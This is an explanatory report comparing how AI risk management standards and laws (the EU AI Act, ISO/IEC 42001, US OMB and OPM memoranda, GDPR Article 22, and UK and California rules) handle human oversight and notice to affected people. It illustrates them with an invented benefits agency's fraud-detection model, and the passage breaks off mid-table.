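# Human oversight and notice of adverse outcomes in AI risk management standards

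## What the standards are and what force they have

An AI risk management standard is a set of practices for finding, judging and reducing the harm that an organisation's AI systems might cause. Government agencies and standards bodies write them for organisations that build or buy AI systems, such as banks, hospitals and public offices. Most standards cover the whole life of a system, from design to retirement. They usually address human oversight, meaning who watches the system while it runs and what that person can do when it goes wrong. Many also address notice, meaning whom the organisation has to tell when the system harms somebody or contributes to a decision against them.

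The word "standard" covers texts of very different force. An organisation can ignore some of them without consequence, while others affect whether it can lawfully sell a product in the European Union.

### Four kinds of text

Voluntary frameworks have the least force. The main American one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, but NIST describes it as voluntary and offers it to organisations of every size and sector. It becomes binding only when someone else requires it, for example a customer who writes it into a contract.

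A management system standard describes how an organisation runs its processes, including who sets policy, who is responsible for what, and how staff record and correct problems. An outside auditor can check an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate. ISO 9001, which covers quality, is a familiar example. The AI equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), published by two international standards bodies. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation must meet the standard's requirements to be certified.

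The European Union relies on a third arrangement, the harmonised standard. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, states its requirements broadly and leaves most of the engineering detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a given requirement, their technical committee drafts it, and the national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then decides whether to cite the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, those who follow the standard gain a "presumption of conformity", which means a regulator must assume they meet the part of the law that the standard covers unless it can show otherwise.

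Following a harmonised standard is optional. CEN's *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft from October 2025, lists a company's alternatives: "common specifications", which the Commission adopts, other standards, or its own technical solution. A company that chooses either of the last two has to show that it complies without relying on the presumption of conformity.

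The public has an interest in how the standards bodies work because their texts acquire legal weight, even though the bodies are not legislatures. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies develop the AI standards.

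The fourth kind is binding instructions. The US Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issues memoranda that those agencies must follow. Memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and uses the term "high-impact" AI. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices for a high-impact use must stop that use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memoranda apply only within the federal executive branch, so they do not bind a private bank or a state office that pays unemployment benefits.

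### "Shall", "should" and "can"

The international and European standards bodies share a drafting convention that fixes the meaning of a few verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can decline and still conform. "Can" means only that something is possible. Drafters apply the convention strictly. When CEN's drafters copied the AI Act's definition of an AI system, they changed "may" to "can" and added a note that the verb represents a possibility.

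Under clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation "shall determine its roles with respect to these AI systems". According to a note under the clause, it "can be helpful" to work through a list of possible roles, such as provider, producer, customer or partner. The note is guidance, so an auditor can fault an organisation for failing to determine its roles but not for ignoring the list.

"Shall" creates a legal duty in the AI Act for everyone within the Act's scope, whereas in ISO/IEC 42001 it sets a condition for conforming to a voluntary standard. NIST's framework avoids the word and instead describes outcomes that a well-run organisation would have reached.

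An organisation can set aside parts of Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. The annex lists reference controls. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a policy, a device or a working practice. Each organisation draws up a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it considers necessary and its justification for including or excluding controls. ISO/IEC notes that organisations may not need every control in Annex A and may add their own.

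For example, an organisation could in principle leave out control A.3.2, on defining and allocating roles, if it justifies the exclusion. It cannot leave out clause 5.3, which requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities, because that clause is in the body of the standard and the exclusion mechanism applies only to controls.

An organisation that excludes a control still has to document every risk it has identified and show in the statement which controls address those risks, so an auditor can spot a gap and ask about it. But two organisations with the same certificate can run different controls, and an outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell which controls each one runs.

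### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a public agency that pays housing and unemployment benefits buys a model from a software company to detect fraud. The model scores every claim. When a score passes a threshold, the system flags the claim as fraudulent and suspends payment. A caseworker monitors the flags and can lift a suspension, but the claimant may miss a rent payment before anyone reviews the case.

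The agency is fictional, but the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives applications for public benefits as an example of the problem the law addresses. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, so it is hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

The software company is the **provider**, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The agency is the **deployer**, because it uses the system in its own work. If the agency's own engineers had built the model, the agency would be both and have the duties of both, because the AI Act also covers systems that an organisation builds for its own use.

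The caseworker is the **overseer**, the person assigned to watch the system and intervene. The US memoranda call this person the "operator", but in the AI Act "operator" means a company or body such as a provider, importer or deployer. The claimant is the **affected person**. CEN's draft defines that term as an individual or group that an AI system affects directly or indirectly, so it plausibly includes the claimant's children too.

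The international vocabulary differs from the European one. In the note to clause 4.1, ISO/IEC places "AI deployers" under "AI producers", alongside developers and testers, and its nearest term for the claimant is "AI subject". A lawyer and an auditor may therefore mean different people by "deployer".

Four communications can follow from the agency's use of the model:

| Communication | What prompts it | Who receives it | At the benefits agency |
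|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | The use of an AI system, whatever the outcome | Everyone subject to the system | A line on the claim form stating that a model scores all claims |
| Adverse-decision notice | A decision against a particular person | That person | A letter telling the claimant that payment has stopped |
| Explanation | Often a request from the person | That person | An account of why payment stopped and what part the model's flag played |
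| Incident report | A malfunction or harm | Usually an authority | A report that a faulty update made the model flag thousands of sound claims |

An organisation can send one of these notices without the others. Claimants learn nothing about their own cases from the line on the claim form, which is true for all of them. A letter can announce the suspension without mentioning a model. The incident report may satisfy a regulator even if the people whose payments stopped are never told that the software was at fault.

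### When the European duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of the duties for high-risk AI, the category subject to strict rules, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices.

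The European Parliament and Council signed this regulation on 8 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law. Some accounts give earlier adoption dates, probably because Parliament had fixed its position on 16 June and the Council had taken its decision on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and other guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. So although the standards are optional, their lateness helped to delay the start date of a binding law.

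The date the duties start to apply to the benefits agency depends on when its system came into use. If the system's design first reaches the EU market after 2 December 2027, the duties apply from the start. They generally do not apply to an older high-risk system until its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

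The grace period also applies to the product design, not to each copy sold. If the software company first sold its fraud model in 2027, the agency could buy the unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, says the Act takes full effect in 2028, but claimants at an agency like this one could wait two years longer.

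Some duties started on time. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. These rules would not oblige the benefits agency to tell a claimant that a model scored the claim, because that duty belongs to the postponed part of the Act.

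The duties to give explanations and report incidents are in a later chapter, which the 2026 regulation did not postpone, so they have formally applied since August. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed. Both duties therefore probably cover few systems before December 2027.

### The first harmonised standard, and the missing ones

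One European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has reached the end of the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026 as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October. Accounts that date the standard to October refer to this citation, not to the publication of the text in July.

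EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Article 17 is one of the postponed provisions, so providers can already follow the cited standard before the duty applies.

CEN's October 2025 text of the standard requires the provider to have a strategy for meeting each of the Act's essential requirements, including human oversight. A separate document covers how to design that oversight. The standard is addressed to providers, so the software company would follow it, but the benefits agency, which only deploys the system, would not.

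Human oversight is covered in a separate document, prEN 18229-3, the third part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It was still labelled a draft ("pr") in August 2026. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was a working draft in October 2025. In its July announcement, CEN-CENELEC called EN 18286 one of the first building blocks and said the wider set of standards that will support the Act includes risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

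### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

In March 2026 ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the international text "without any modification". This does not mean that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate complies with the AI Act.

European adoption required the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, to make the text a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards by September 2026. Adoption places no duty on companies and does not give those that follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A standard gives that presumption only after the Commission has requested it for the purposes of the Act and cited it in the Official Journal.

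The foreword to EN 18286 refers to the Commission's request, and Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the EU AI Act. EN ISO/IEC 42001 has no such annex. Its technical content dates from December 2023, before the EU adopted the Act.

ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and lets each organisation set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. CEN's draft, by contrast, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm. The draft also defines quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements.

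Under ISO/IEC 42001, the benefits agency would treat both undetected fraud and wrongful suspensions as risks and decide how much of each to tolerate. It would still have to assess the system's impact on individuals, including claimants. But an organisation does not show that it meets a legal limit by setting its own tolerance for harm.

The work done to earn a certificate still has some value. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, points organisations that already use ISO/IEC 42001 to a mapping between the AI Act's obligations and their existing management system, so they can reuse procedures and records and add what is missing. A provider may also still offer ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence, as one of the "other standards".

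### Texts in revision

In August 2026, NIST's website still carried AI RMF 1.0, with a notice that a revised version was in progress. The White House had told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. That instruction does not cover human oversight or notice to affected people, but NIST could change those parts too. Until it issues the new version, the 2023 text is the one to use.

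ISO and IEC are also preparing a document devoted entirely to oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote, on 24 November 2025. The German public consultation on the draft ran until 16 February 2026. In June 2026 the British catalogue entry, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), still showed the November draft. Since the document offers guidance, as its title indicates, the final version will probably consist mainly of recommendations, which an agency could decline without failing an audit.

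## Which decisions the duties cover

Lawmakers usually limit oversight and notice duties to important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or a benefit, in which an AI system plays a large enough part. The lists of important decisions are fairly similar from one law to the next. The laws differ more on how large the system's part must be and whether the duties still apply when a person makes the final decision.

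### "A principal basis"

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB memorandum M-25-21, sets the American federal test. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include civil rights, privacy, safety, and access to housing, credit, employment and government services. Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and a chance for affected people to appeal.

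OMB does not define "principal basis" or specify how much weight an output must have to qualify as one. The phrase "a principal basis", rather than "the principal basis", suggests that a decision can have several, so a model's score could qualify alongside a caseworker's notes.

A use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the duties merely by having an official sign each decision. An official's involvement can still affect whether a use is high-impact because, according to an OMB footnote, AI can be part of the process behind a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it.

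OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including hiring, deciding continued eligibility for benefits, and detecting fraud against government services. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reopen the matter at any time, and the agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons. The list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for these kinds of decisions, which weakens the presumption because an agency can rebut it by concluding that its system does not play that role.

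### OPM's reading for hiring

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum of 27 August to the heads of departments and agencies, explains in detail how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, interprets "principal basis". The memorandum covers only hiring. OPM says an AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. It does not argue that human oversight by itself exempts a system, but that the official's own review gives the decision a separate justification, so the decision no longer rests on the AI output.

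A model might summarise how each job application matches the required qualifications, with references to the documents. OPM would generally not treat this model as high-impact if an official reads the whole application and decides on that basis. OPM applies the same reasoning to tools that propose which applicants to reject, and even to tools that score and rank them, but an official must be able to trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

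OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve the outputs without checking the underlying record, the use is high-impact despite the review step on paper. The same applies if an official's written reasons for rejecting someone only repeat the model's. The official should also be someone who would have reached the same result from the source documents, a condition that is demanding and hard to verify.

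OPM consulted OMB, but OPM's assessments are not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if they conflict with it. Each agency still has to examine its own workflow and document its conclusion.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that some agencies had already used similar logic in their public lists of AI systems. They often concluded that a tool was not high-impact if it did not directly make the decision. OPM's position is stricter because it requires both an independent review and a human decision.

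### "Solely automated" decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The test in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, looks much narrower. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards.

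Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, Article 22 still applies if an employee only clicks "confirm" on an automated decision, even though a literal reading suggests otherwise. A reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their part to be more than symbolic.

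Later that year, in Case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in another direction. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

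The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. The bank made the final decision but could not explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would owe no explanation if, as it argued, it had made no decision. After the ruling, a score can still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee makes the final decision. The Court did not say how heavily the bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. It is also less clear how the reasoning applies when one organisation produces and uses the score.

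The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that is separate from the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiations on the package will probably run well into 2027. Until they finish, the existing wording applies.

### What counts as human involvement in Britain and California

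The UK kept the term "solely automated" but wrote a test for it into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but an organisation applying the test must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling (using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count. The Act permits solely automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, but sets tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. For most decisions, the test therefore determines whether safeguards apply, not whether the decision is lawful.

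California's privacy regulator goes further and lists what the person must do. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology came into force in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

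- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

A reviewer who studies every case but cannot change the result does not count. An earlier California draft also covered tools whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision, a standard close to the federal "principal basis". The regulator removed that language in 2025 after businesses objected that the draft was too broad.

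### The AI Act's test of purpose

Under the AI Act, a system intended for one of the uses in Annex III is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

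The provider classifies the system before selling it or putting it into service, so the result cannot depend on how carefully a particular caseworker uses it. The classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the product. If a company markets a general chatbot for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A deployer that gives an ordinary tool a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties.

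Article 6(3) exempts a system within an Annex III use if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** A system can sort school applications by the grade applied for, but not by the applicant's merit.
- **It improves the result of completed human work.** A system can flag contradictions in a finished decision, but it cannot substitute a materially different outcome.
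- **It detects patterns in past decisions.** A system can point out that an official's eligibility checks depart from earlier practice, as long as a person properly reviews the discrepancy before changing anything.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** A system can find the relevant legal provisions for a caseworker, but it cannot recommend what to decide in the case.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider also cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, because the Commission assesses connected modules, including AI agents that work together, by their combined effect.

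Human review can count towards an exemption. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples for providers, a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits caseworker is exempt, partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information before deciding. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the caseworker remains responsible for the decision. The guidelines do not let a provider exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement, because the system's task must also be limited.

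OPM and the Commission could therefore classify the same recruitment tool differently. OPM accepts that a tool for ranking applicants can fall outside the federal duties if an official properly reviews the results. In the EU, evaluating job candidates is an Annex III use, and the Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task.

The provider itself decides whether it qualifies for an exemption, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the 2026 changes kept this registration but reduced the information required. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

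The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Two caseworkers at the benefits agency

At the invented benefits agency, a caseworker looks at the case only after payment has stopped. The suspension is therefore solely automated and based only on the model's output, however careful the later review is.

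Suppose the agency changes the procedure so that payment stops only after a caseworker confirms the flag. One caseworker confirms every flag within seconds. Another reopens the file, compares the claimant's documents with the reason for the flag and often rejects it. The tests would probably give these results:

| Test | Caseworker confirms in seconds | Caseworker reopens the file |
|---|---|---|
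| M-25-21, on OPM's reasoning | High-impact | Not high-impact, if the agency documents why |
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated | Not solely automated, unless the caseworker still draws strongly on the score |
| UK Act of 2025 | Solely automated | Not solely automated, though the use of profiling counts against the agency |
| California regulations | Covered | Not covered, if the caseworker understands the score and can change the result |
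| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

Two of the rows are hypothetical. M-25-21 would apply only if this were a US federal agency, and OPM wrote its reasoning for hiring, not benefits. California's regulations apply to private businesses, and their list of significant decisions includes lending, housing and employment but not public benefits. The California row therefore shows how the test would treat a private lender with a similar model and staff.

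The AI Act row is the most certain because the European Commission gives an almost identical example. In its example, a system flags benefit applications for possible fraud, and a case handler then decides whether they are fraudulent. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The agency's model would not qualify for an exemption, since it very likely profiles claimants when it scores them for fraud.

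Even the careful caseworker opens only the files that the model has flagged. A claimant she clears has still been investigated, and may have waited longer for a decision than claimants who were not flagged. OPM's approach is based on what justifies the final decision, so it can leave out the model's influence on who is investigated. A federal agency could avoid this by treating the opening of an investigation as a separate "action" under M-25-21, but OMB does not tell agencies to do so.

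### Do these tests reward nominal review?

Critics of tests based on human involvement argue that they let organisations avoid the rules by adding a confirmation step. This costs very little compared with testing and monitoring a system, so organisations have a reason to do it even if the reviewer rarely changes a decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, made a related criticism of the OPM memorandum in comments to FedScoop. He considered the guidance a positive step overall, but worried that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be classed as high-impact. His main example was AI that assesses and recommends job applicants. OMB recognises in M-25-21 that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but requires the minimum practices only when the output is a principal basis for the decision.

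None of the texts allows a purely nominal review, and OPM, the European data protection authorities and California's regulator all require the reviewer to examine the case. It is hard to find out whether reviewers do so, especially since people often accept automated outputs with little checking. Under M-25-21, an agency must train the system's operators and monitor its effects only if the use is high-impact. An agency that relies on careful review to leave that category therefore no longer has to follow the practices most likely to reveal poor reviewing. OPM closes part of this gap for hiring by making sampling and quality checks a condition for résumé screening. Its model paperwork also calls for a new determination if audits show that the review is not working, although each agency still judges its own compliance.

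The main objection to a broader test is that it would burden trivial uses. If every tool that informed a decision were covered, an agency might need an impact assessment for a translation program or a document search. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies were "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. OPM believes this caution reduces the speed and quality of government hiring, which has a target average of 80 days. The European Commission likewise says it wants to avoid unnecessary burdens for most systems in the areas covered by Annex III.

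The burden is real, but it supports some kind of exemption more strongly than it supports a human-involvement test. Article 6(3) can exempt the translation program and the document search because their tasks are limited, regardless of how diligent the caseworker is. An inspector can also check a system's task from its documentation more easily than whether hundreds of reviewers are paying attention. Anex-Ries and OPM both point out that agencies may still use high-impact AI if they apply the safeguards.

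The European approach also has a drawback, because the benefits agency could not reduce its duties by improving its review. Its system would be classified the same way whether caseworkers opened every file or none. It is not known whether this discourages agencies from reviewing carefully, because the duties for such systems have not yet begun.

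## Building systems that a person can stop or overrule

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. This ability protects people only if the overseer learns of a problem early enough and the correction takes effect before the harm occurs.

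### Where oversight comes among the risk controls

Product safety engineers rank the ways of controlling a risk, and prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management, has a clause on this "hierarchy of risk control". *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, explains that providers should first make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training for users only as a last resort. VDE finds no such ranking in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which covers risk management, but Article 9 does list similar measures in the same order and reserves mitigation measures for risks that design cannot eliminate.

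At the invented benefits agency, a safer design would let the model flag claims but not stop payments. A protective measure might cap the number of payments the system can suspend in a day. User information might include a warning in the manual that the model is unreliable for people with irregular earnings.

Human oversight belongs to more than one stage of risk control, since a stop button is a protective measure and the instructions on when to press it are user information. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes oversight as an external risk control, which the provider has to implement and verify.

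Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a cross-disciplinary research seminar, likewise treats oversight as one safety layer in a larger system, because oversight cannot address every risk. It also counts the risks that people add by intervening. For example, a caseworker might lift a suspension that should have stayed in place.

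The provider therefore cannot make up for a poor model just by assigning a caseworker. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. VDE notes that the provider may not put the system on the market if the risk remaining after all controls is unacceptable. An overseer who always arrives too late hardly reduces the risk, so the provider would have to redesign the system.

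### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Under Article 14(3), a provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider has to identify them all before the system goes on sale, so the software company cannot leave the benefits agency to devise its own oversight afterwards.

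The company might build a control that lifts a suspension and a log of who used it. It might then specify that the agency must check new suspensions every working day. The check will not work if the agency has too few caseworkers, and the company does not directly control how many it employs.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to limit how far a provider can rely on deployers, since it has clauses on the conditions for measures that deployers implement and on "limitations on residual risk". In February 2026, oversight was still part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. By August, CEN-CENELEC had given oversight its own draft. The May draft of prEN 18228 cites the broader document, so the committee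 will have to reconcile the two.

DIN, the German standards body, sells the oversight draft for 105.20 euros but publishes its contents list for free. The German consultation on the draft closed on 7 October and, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the one on prEN 18228 closed on 11 November. In the order of the listed clauses, the provider first identifies risk scenarios, then considers the "reaction timeframe", and then selects and documents its measures. Other clauses cover cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, as well as "overload and conflict".

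One clause covers notifications that the deployer implements, but its heading does not identify the recipients. The recipients could be overseers who need an alert, so the clause is not evidence of a duty to notify claimants.

### From a risk scenario to a time limit

"Wrongful suspension" is too vague a risk to design against. A scenario describes how the harm happens. In one, the model mistakes a claimant's back pay for undeclared income and suspends her benefit, and she cannot pay her rent. In another, a faulty update makes the model flag thousands of valid claims overnight. A caseworker could spot the first error by reading the file, but the second is easier to see in the daily totals.

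For each scenario, the provider can then ask whether a person could intervene in time:

**detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm**

Detection time runs from the system's output until the overseer notices a possible problem. Decision time is how long the overseer takes to work out what to do, and action time is how long the correction takes to have an effect. Time to harm also starts at the system's output. The overseer can prevent the harm only if the first three times add up to less than the time to harm. This condition follows from what it means to prevent something, so a provider can use it whatever the final wording of the European standard.

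Suppose the model flags the claimant's case and stops her payment five days before her rent is due. A caseworker reaches the file after six days and needs one more to check her payslips. The agency's payment system then takes three days to send the money, so the correction takes ten days and she is paid five days after her rent is due.

The agency could work faster or delay the suspension:

| | Present procedure | Faster review and payment | Suspension delayed by 14 days |
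|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| Decision | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Action | 3 days | 1 day | 3 days |
| Total | 10 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| Time to harm | 5 days | 5 days | 19 days |
| In time? | No | Yes, by 1 day | Yes, by 9 days |

A better-trained caseworker would barely help under the present procedure, since the decision takes only one of the ten days. Most of the delay comes from the queue and the payment system.

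Faster review leaves a margin of one day, which may not be enough. If four days is an average, some claimants wait longer, and others have rent due the day after the suspension. The agency should calculate the margin from a slow case and an early rent date. Delaying the suspension is more reliable, but the agency then pays fraudulent claims for two more weeks and may never recover the money. It could keep immediate suspension for cases where it has strong evidence besides the score.

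### Choosing a kind of oversight

CEN-CENELEC groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In ordinary usage, these terms differ mainly in when a person looks at the system's work.

In retrospective review, someone examines outputs after they have taken effect. This is adequate if the harm is slow or easy to undo, as when a model files letters in the wrong folder. The agency currently reviews suspensions this way, which fails the timing condition for the claimant whose rent is due in five days.

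An alert notifies the overseer when a measure crosses a set limit, so alerts work best for problems that somebody has foreseen. The agency could set one to go off when the model suspends twice as many payments in a day as usual, which would catch the faulty update within hours. The same alert would miss the back pay error if the error affected only ten claimants a week.

With continuous monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs. In a control room, someone who stays attentive can detect problems very quickly. Monitoring would achieve little at the agency, because a caseworker cannot tell a good flag from a bad one without opening the file.

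The number of cases matters as much as the speed of each review. Suppose the agency's caseworkers can review 50 flags a day and usually receive 40. The faulty update adds 2,000 in one night. The company repairs the model the next morning, but the usual 40 flags keep arriving, so caseworkers can review only ten of the backlog each day and need 200 working days to clear it. The agency needs a way to cancel all the suspensions from that night at once.

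Some systems, such as those that help control an electricity grid, may have to act within a fraction of a second, faster than anyone could react. The provider then has to limit in advance what the system can do, or add an automatic cut-out. People can review the system's behaviour afterwards and decide whether to keep using it. VDE says providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override.

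Article 14 allows some flexibility for fast systems. Providers have to build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible", and give overseers the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". But fast systems are not exempt from the general duty of effective oversight in paragraph 1. Courts have not yet decided how little human intervention still counts as "effective".

### Does a person have to approve each decision?

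In this debate, a person "in the loop" has to act before a decision takes effect, whereas a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in its guide to Article 14 that a person usually needs to validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid a family should get, and an official checks every amount. In what AESIA calls "on-the-loop" oversight, a person can reverse an action only after the system has carried it out. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk uses, because the damage to people's rights may be hard to undo.

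*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring that overseers can intervene effectively, and holds that overseers are by definition not needed for every decision. An alert supervisor who can stop the system may protect people better than an official who approves everything without reading it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) also concludes that Article 14 requires the ability to override, not the presence of a human.

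The wording of Article 14 favours this second reading. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, including deciding not to use the system "in any particular situation". It does not bar the system from acting before they have reviewed the case. Paragraph 5 does, but only for remote biometric identification. If every high-risk system already needed approval before acting, much of paragraph 5 would be unnecessary.

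AESIA's guide is not binding, but its advice is sensible for an agency whose review comes too late. Article 22 of the GDPR may also require more than Article 14 of the AI Act, because the agency's suspensions are solely automated. The agency might comply with Article 14 and still need a caseworker to approve suspensions, or a legal ground for suspending without approval.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

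Paragraph 4(d) covers individual outputs, and 4(e) covers the running system. The draft standard has separate clauses on three functions for outputs and on the transition to a safe state:

| Function | What the overseer does | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves the output unused | Ignores a flag, and payment continues |
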